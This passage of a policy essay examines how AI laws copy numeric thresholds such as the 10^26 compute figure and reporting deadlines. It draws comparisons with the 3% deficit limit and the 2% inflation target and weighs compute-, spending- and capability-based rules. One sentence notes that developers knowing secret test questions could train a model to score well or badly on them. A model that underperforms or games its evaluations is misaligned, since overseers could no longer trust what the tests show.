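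Foreign governments shouldn't treat the delay as evidence for or against the high-risk category. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Most of the high-risk requirements are still in the act, so if they were too demanding in 2025, they will still be too demanding in 2027.

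The EU also changed some of the substance by adding two bans, one on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A country that copied the EU's list of bans in 2025, as Kazakhstan seems to have done in part, did so before these two were added.

In incident reporting, too, the copied limits have taken effect before the original ones. The 15-day deadline in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 73 will therefore probably cover few incidents before December 2027. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which took its main limits from Article 73, is already in use, and Steptoe (2026) points out that the new regulation does not defer the duties behind it.

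The EU's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches may also change, because the Commission proposed lengthening it in November 2025 as part of a wider reform of digital law. The AI part of that package is now law, but the European Parliament was still working on the data part in April 2026, according to Lewis Silkin.

If the longer limit becomes law, New York and Illinois will still give AI developers 72 hours. They would have little reason to follow Europe, since their deadline more likely came from American cybersecurity rules. But it would be harder to defend 72 hours as the usual international limit.

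### Copying a number or referring to another law

A copied number doesn't change automatically when its source does, because once enacted it is part of the adopter's own law. To update it, somebody has to notice the change, decide that it matters and persuade a legislature or ministry to act. If the drafters never acknowledged where they got the number, their successors may not know which law to watch. If the number was part of a political bargain, even its supporters may prefer not to reopen it.

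Drafters can avoid this by referring to another rule instead of repeating its contents. The EU's new regulation, which moves the reporting of some incidents to the AI Office, applies paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 instead of restating the deadlines. If the EU later changes 15 days to 10 in that article, the deadline for reports to the AI Office will change too. The code of practice restates the numbers, so somebody would have to edit it.

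A law that refers to another government's rule, rather than copying its number, can become unclear if that rule is revoked. If California had defined a frontier model as "any model that companies must report under Executive Order 14110", lawyers could have argued over whether the definition still covered anything after the order was revoked in January 2025. States avoided this problem by copying the number. A reference also lets another government change the law without the approval of the legislature that wrote it.

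California, New York and Illinois take a middle approach, in which a developer can meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard that the state accepts. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Illinois's version is broader, and it also requires the federal standard to match the state's requirements on assessing catastrophic risk and on independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard in Illinois also breaks state law if it fails to comply with that standard.

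Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 48 hours and Illinois accepts the federal rule as equivalent. A developer could then follow the 48-hour deadline for both governments, while the Illinois statute would keep its 72-hour deadline for everyone else. This would reduce duplicate work, but it wouldn't correct the state's number if 72 hours turned out to be a poor choice. It also wouldn't change which models the state covers, because these clauses affect a developer's duties and not the 10^26 definition.

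California's Department of Technology reviews the definition every year and must follow a suitable federal one. That duty would help if Congress chose a better number. If Congress enacted 10^26 and later repealed it, the department would have no federal definition to follow and would need its own reasons for keeping or changing the figure.

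## Is it reasonable to copy a number that has not been shown to be right?

Nobody has shown whether 10^26 or 3 × 10^25 operations is the better threshold, but a legislature that wants a compute threshold has to choose some number. *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (Vermeule, 2015) argues that a choice like this can be arbitrary and still rational. That is a good defence of picking an unproven number, but a weaker defence of copying one.

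### When the reasons run out

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, distinguishes first-order from second-order reasons. A first-order reason favours one option over the others. A second-order reason is a reason to choose one of the options, even if nothing favours any particular one.

In one of Vermeule's examples, the law required the US secretary of the interior to decide whether a horned lizard of the Sonoran desert was a threatened species, but nobody knew how many lizards there were. Scientists had discredited the old method of counting droppings, and the newer method of catching and marking the animals hadn't yet produced reliable figures. The secretary found that the lizard populations were still viable, and an appeals court rejected that finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule points out that the court could have rejected the opposite finding for the same reason.

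The same test works for 10^26. The objection that nobody has measured where the danger begins applies equally to 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, so it is no reason to prefer either. There are good reasons to rule out some other numbers, such as 10^20, which would cover a huge number of harmless models. Evidence can narrow the range, but legislators then have to pick from what is left. When asked about California's casualty threshold, Senator Wiener's communications director said "We had to pick a number", which is a second-order reason.

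It might seem safer to pick the lowest number in the range, but Vermeule denies that rationality requires this. Someone who can't attach probabilities to the outcomes can weigh the worst case against the best:

weighted cost = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

Here α runs from 0 (complete optimism) to 1 (complete pessimism). Suppose a threshold of 10^25 causes society a loss of between 10 and 30, depending on how many harmless models it burdens. Suppose 10^26 causes a loss of between 0 and 100, depending on whether it misses a dangerous model. With these invented figures, the weighted losses are 10 + 20α and 100α, so the lower threshold is better whenever α is above 1/8. Decision theory does not determine α, so two legislatures could agree on every fact and still reasonably choose different thresholds because one was more pessimistic than the other.

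A legislature that copies the American figure of 10^26 also copies another government's attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing. The figure suited South Korea's ministry, which wanted a lenient rule, but it might be too lenient for a state with more worried voters.

Vermeule also assumes that officials have already gathered any information worth gathering. He agrees with a court that made the National Park Service study the effects of more cruise ships in Glacier Bay, Alaska, because inexpensive studies could have removed much of the uncertainty. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, there was no model above 10^26 to study. By July 2026, when Illinois adopted the same number, officials could have asked developers for the training compute and safety-test results of dozens of models. The answers might not have settled the matter, but asking would have taken little effort. Vermeule's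 argument is therefore a weaker defense for legislatures that copy the number later.

Vermeule also discusses copying directly, citing the economist John Maynard Keynes's observation that people who distrust their own judgement fall back on everyone else's. This is sensible if the others know more. But if the others were also copying, their choices contain no new information, and a guess can spread to everyone. Illinois, for example, could learn little from New York's use of 10^26 beyond what it could already learn from California's.

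### What a shared number is good for

Copying a number has some practical benefits even if the number is wrong. One is that developers can tell whether a law covers them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds in *Beyond FLOPs*, but agree that the criteria have to be clear, because a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. A number that companies and their lawyers already use is about as clear as a rule can be. Copying reduces compliance costs only modestly, though.

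A shared threshold also makes reports easier to compare. In April 2025, a state with a threshold of 10^25 could have received many more incident reports than a neighbour with 10^26, simply because it covered about fifteen times as many models. (If every report gave the model's training compute, officials could sort them afterwards and wouldn't need the same threshold.)

Small legislatures probably gain the most from copying. One that meets for a few weeks a year is unlikely to produce a better estimate than California's, and if ten states each paid for a study, they would mostly learn that nobody knows the right number. Copying a number also gives local lobbyists less opportunity to influence it. California's revenue floor and maximum fines moved in the industry's favour once legislators started bargaining over them, and a state that reconsiders the numbers invites the same pressure.

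However, one number may not suit every purpose. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, which took effect in January 2025. The rule prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological. Biden's executive order, which remained in force for a few more weeks, used 10^26 and 10^23. The Treasury's general figure was a tenth of the order's, while its biological figure was ten times higher. Each of these figures may have made sense for its own purpose, but they can't all mark the point where AI becomes dangerous.

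### If ten jurisdictions copy one mistake

Suppose that ten jurisdictions each have a 30% chance of choosing a bad number. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten choose badly is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. If nine of them copy the first, it is 30%.

| | Independent choice | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 0.0006% | 30% |
| Chance that all ten are right | 2.8% | 70% |
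| Chance that at least one is wrong | 97% | 30% |
| Average number that are wrong | 3 | 3 |

Copying a number doesn't make any one jurisdiction more likely to have a bad one, but it means they are all right or all wrong together. Whether that is worse than choosing independently depends on how the harm spreads. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, the safety tests that one of the ten jurisdictions requires can protect people in the other nine, so one good rule provides much of the protection. Independent choice makes at least one good rule almost certain. But if a developer can move to the laxest jurisdiction and do harm everywhere from there, a single bad rule is enough to expose everyone, so copying is much safer.

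For the large American developers, the first case seems closer to the truth. No leading company is likely to give up its customers in California, New York and Illinois. But a number can also be too strict, and then one jurisdiction's mistake can burden developers everywhere.

The example leaves out the cost of complying with ten different rules. It also assumes that the copiers are as likely to be right as the jurisdiction they copy. If the first jurisdiction has only a 10% chance of choosing badly, copying reduces the average number of bad choices from three to one. Ten legislatures that all consult the same experts and the same list of models also wouldn't choose independently, so they could share an error without any copying.

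The largest omission is what officials can learn over time. After a few years of different rules, they can see which ones missed dangerous models or wasted effort, and a jurisdiction with a bad number can copy a better one. If every jurisdiction has copied the first number, there is no better one to copy. So copying is much easier to defend once there are results, and the three states copied before there were any.

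All three laws already share one gap, since they probably miss most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. Europe had a different number, which provided a working alternative to compare them with.

A federal law that overrides state rules could remove that kind of comparison within the United States, because no state could then try 10^25. The draft Great American AI Act also uses 10^26, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026). OpenAI has proposed writing the three states' laws into national law and then overriding state rules, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

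### The 3% deficit limit

EU countries are supposed to keep their yearly government deficits to 3% of GDP (the value of what the economy produces in a year) and their debts to 60%. Both limits entered EU law through the Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992. But officials came up with the 3% figure at the French finance ministry in 1981, according to *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille*, ENSAE's announcement of a talk by someone who was there.

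Abeille later told the newspaper *Le Parisien* that they had settled on 3% in less than an hour and "without any theoretical reflection", as translated in CounterPunch's *How Europe’s Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014). This is one man's recollection three decades later, and it may be embellished. But Bruxelles2's *The 3% bar* reports that a European Commission spokesperson, asked by a journalist where the limit came from, also called it not really scientific.

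There is a calculation that appears to justify the number. A country's debt stays at the same share of GDP if

deficit = growth of GDP × debt

with the deficit and the debt both measured as shares of GDP. VoxEU's *Maastricht values* explains that 5% was a reasonable assumption for growth at the time, made up of about 3% real growth and just under 2% inflation. That gives

0.05 × 60% = 3%

The two limits are therefore consistent with each other. But the French officials chose 3% ten years before the treaty, so the number can't have come from this calculation. At most, the calculation helped the negotiators accept it.

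Critics disagreed about whether the limits were too strict or too loose. *‘Excessive Deficits’*, an early economic analysis, found the Maastricht requirements much stricter than governments needed to stay solvent. Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted a limit of 1% for countries that had joined the euro, according to CVCE, a research centre on European history. Vermeule would take persistent disagreement among experts as a sign that there may be no further reasons to choose one number over another.

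Later evidence did weaken the case for 3%, because growth in much of Europe fell well below 5%. At 3% growth, a government that always runs a 3% deficit ends up with a debt of 100% of GDP. To keep the debt at 60%, the deficit limit would have to be

0.03 × 60% = 1.8%

In response to evidence, the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, including how quickly governments must reduce their debts, but it kept the 3% deficit limit and the 60% debt limit. Even so, the deficit limit has one advantage over the 10^26 compute threshold, because anyone can put a new growth rate into the formula and see which way the limit should move, while no such formula connects training compute to danger.

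### The 2% inflation target

New Zealand was the first country to give its central bank a formal inflation target. In 1988 its finance minister, Roger Douglas, said in a television interview that inflation should come down to between 0 and 1%. Officials allowed for the fact that price indexes tend to overstate inflation, and the first formal target, in 1990, was 0 to 2%. Don Brash, who ran the central bank, later described the minister's figure as almost a chance remark.

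Canada announced in 1991 that it would bring inflation down to 2% by the end of 1995. Sweden and Britain also adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s, and the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of Japan formally adopted 2% in 2012 and 2013. The top of New Zealand's target range was 2% in 1990, but the country changed the range to 0–3% in 1996 and 1–3% in 2002. So 2% became the middle of New Zealand's range only after other countries had made it their goal.

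The financial crisis of 2008 provided evidence that 2% might be too low. Central banks fight recessions by cutting interest rates, but they can't cut them far below zero. In normal times the interest rate is roughly

real interest rate + expected inflation

If the normal real interest rate is 2% and people expect 2% inflation, a central bank can cut its rate by about four percentage points before reaching zero. If the normal real rate falls to 0.5%, it can cut by only about 2.5 points. The Federal Reserve cut by about five points in 2007 and 2008 and reached zero. In 2010 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and two colleagues suggested that 4% might be a better inflation target. The main central banks stayed at 2%, partly because they feared that raising the target once would make people expect them to raise it again.

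That fear makes sense for inflation. If companies and workers expect prices to rise by 2%, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps make that happen. Much of the target's value comes from people knowing it and expecting it to last, so a slightly wrong number that everyone trusts can work better than a perfect one that keeps changing. A compute threshold is different, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is equally dangerous no matter how many legislatures agree on 10^26.

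The inflation target is therefore a good precedent for copying numbers used mainly to coordinate people, such as those that set a common format or a date for filing reports, but a poor one for copying numbers meant to identify dangerous models.

### Rules based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Unlike California's law, such a law would cover a rich company that kept the training compute of all its models just below 10^26 operations.

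A spending threshold needs a number too, though, and the candidates are no better supported. Anthropic's suggestion of $1 billion a year in research spending started as an example, just as 10^26 did. But the exact number may matter less, because a threshold needs much less evidence when few companies are close to it. Suppose that five companies each spend more than $10 billion a year on AI and the next one spends $300 million. Then thresholds of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion would all cover the same five companies. By contrast, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in April 2025 would have increased the number of covered models from two to about 30.

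The gap can close as new companies grow. A spending rule also misses a small company that cheaply trains a dangerous model. And because it identifies companies rather than models, legislators need a second rule for which models need testing. Without one, a large developer would have to test all its models, including ones like spam filters.

### Rules based on what a model can do

The most direct approach is to measure what a model can do and regulate it if it can do something dangerous. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that this is feasible for hacking, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder.

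Even a hacking test needs numbers. Suppose that officials give a model 100 known flaws and regulate it if it exploits at least 50. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would exploit about 10 of them if it had one attempt at each. With ten attempts at each, its chance per flaw is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

and it would exploit about 65. The same model is unregulated under one version of the test and regulated under the other. Officials have to choose the number of attempts as well as the pass mark, and no experiment can tell them how much hacking ability is too much.

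| | Training compute | Developer's size or spending | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer tell in advance? | Yes | Yes | Only by forecasting |
| Can outsiders check it? | Mostly, from computing records | Mostly, from accounts | Yes for hacking, less so for biology |
| How closely does it track danger? | Loosely | Loosely | Most closely, for what the test covers |
| What makes it out of date? | Better algorithms | Inflation and cheaper development | New attacks and new defences |
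| What number does it need? | Operations | Dollars | A pass mark and a number of attempts |

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes this third approach for hacking. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

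The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House said in August that the voluntary framework was complete but didn't publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models are included. A developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, and may never hear the result.

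The 30-day figure is public, but it seems to come from bargaining. An earlier draft had 90 days, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the cut as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and others more sympathetic to industry. De Mooy complains that the rules don't make clear when the 30 days start or what happens when they run out. Some incident-reporting deadlines have much the same problem.

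Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, which is a reason to keep the questions secret and a weaker reason to keep the threshold secret. No state or foreign government can copy a secret threshold, which prevents one kind of shared error, but outsiders also can't check the number for mistakes.

The government has also restricted access to AI models without a published threshold. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action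 against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without public criteria, it is hard for anyone to tell whether it was.

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls, which for decades have used published figures, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could keep their hacking tests classified and publish a simpler screening threshold, based on computation or capability, which they would need the authority to update. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, those near the threshold could plan ahead, and outsiders could argue about whether it was in the right place.

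The NSA may want to test AI models without screening them first. In August, a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If it tested every model, officials wouldn't need a number to decide which ones to test, but they would still need one to decide which had failed.
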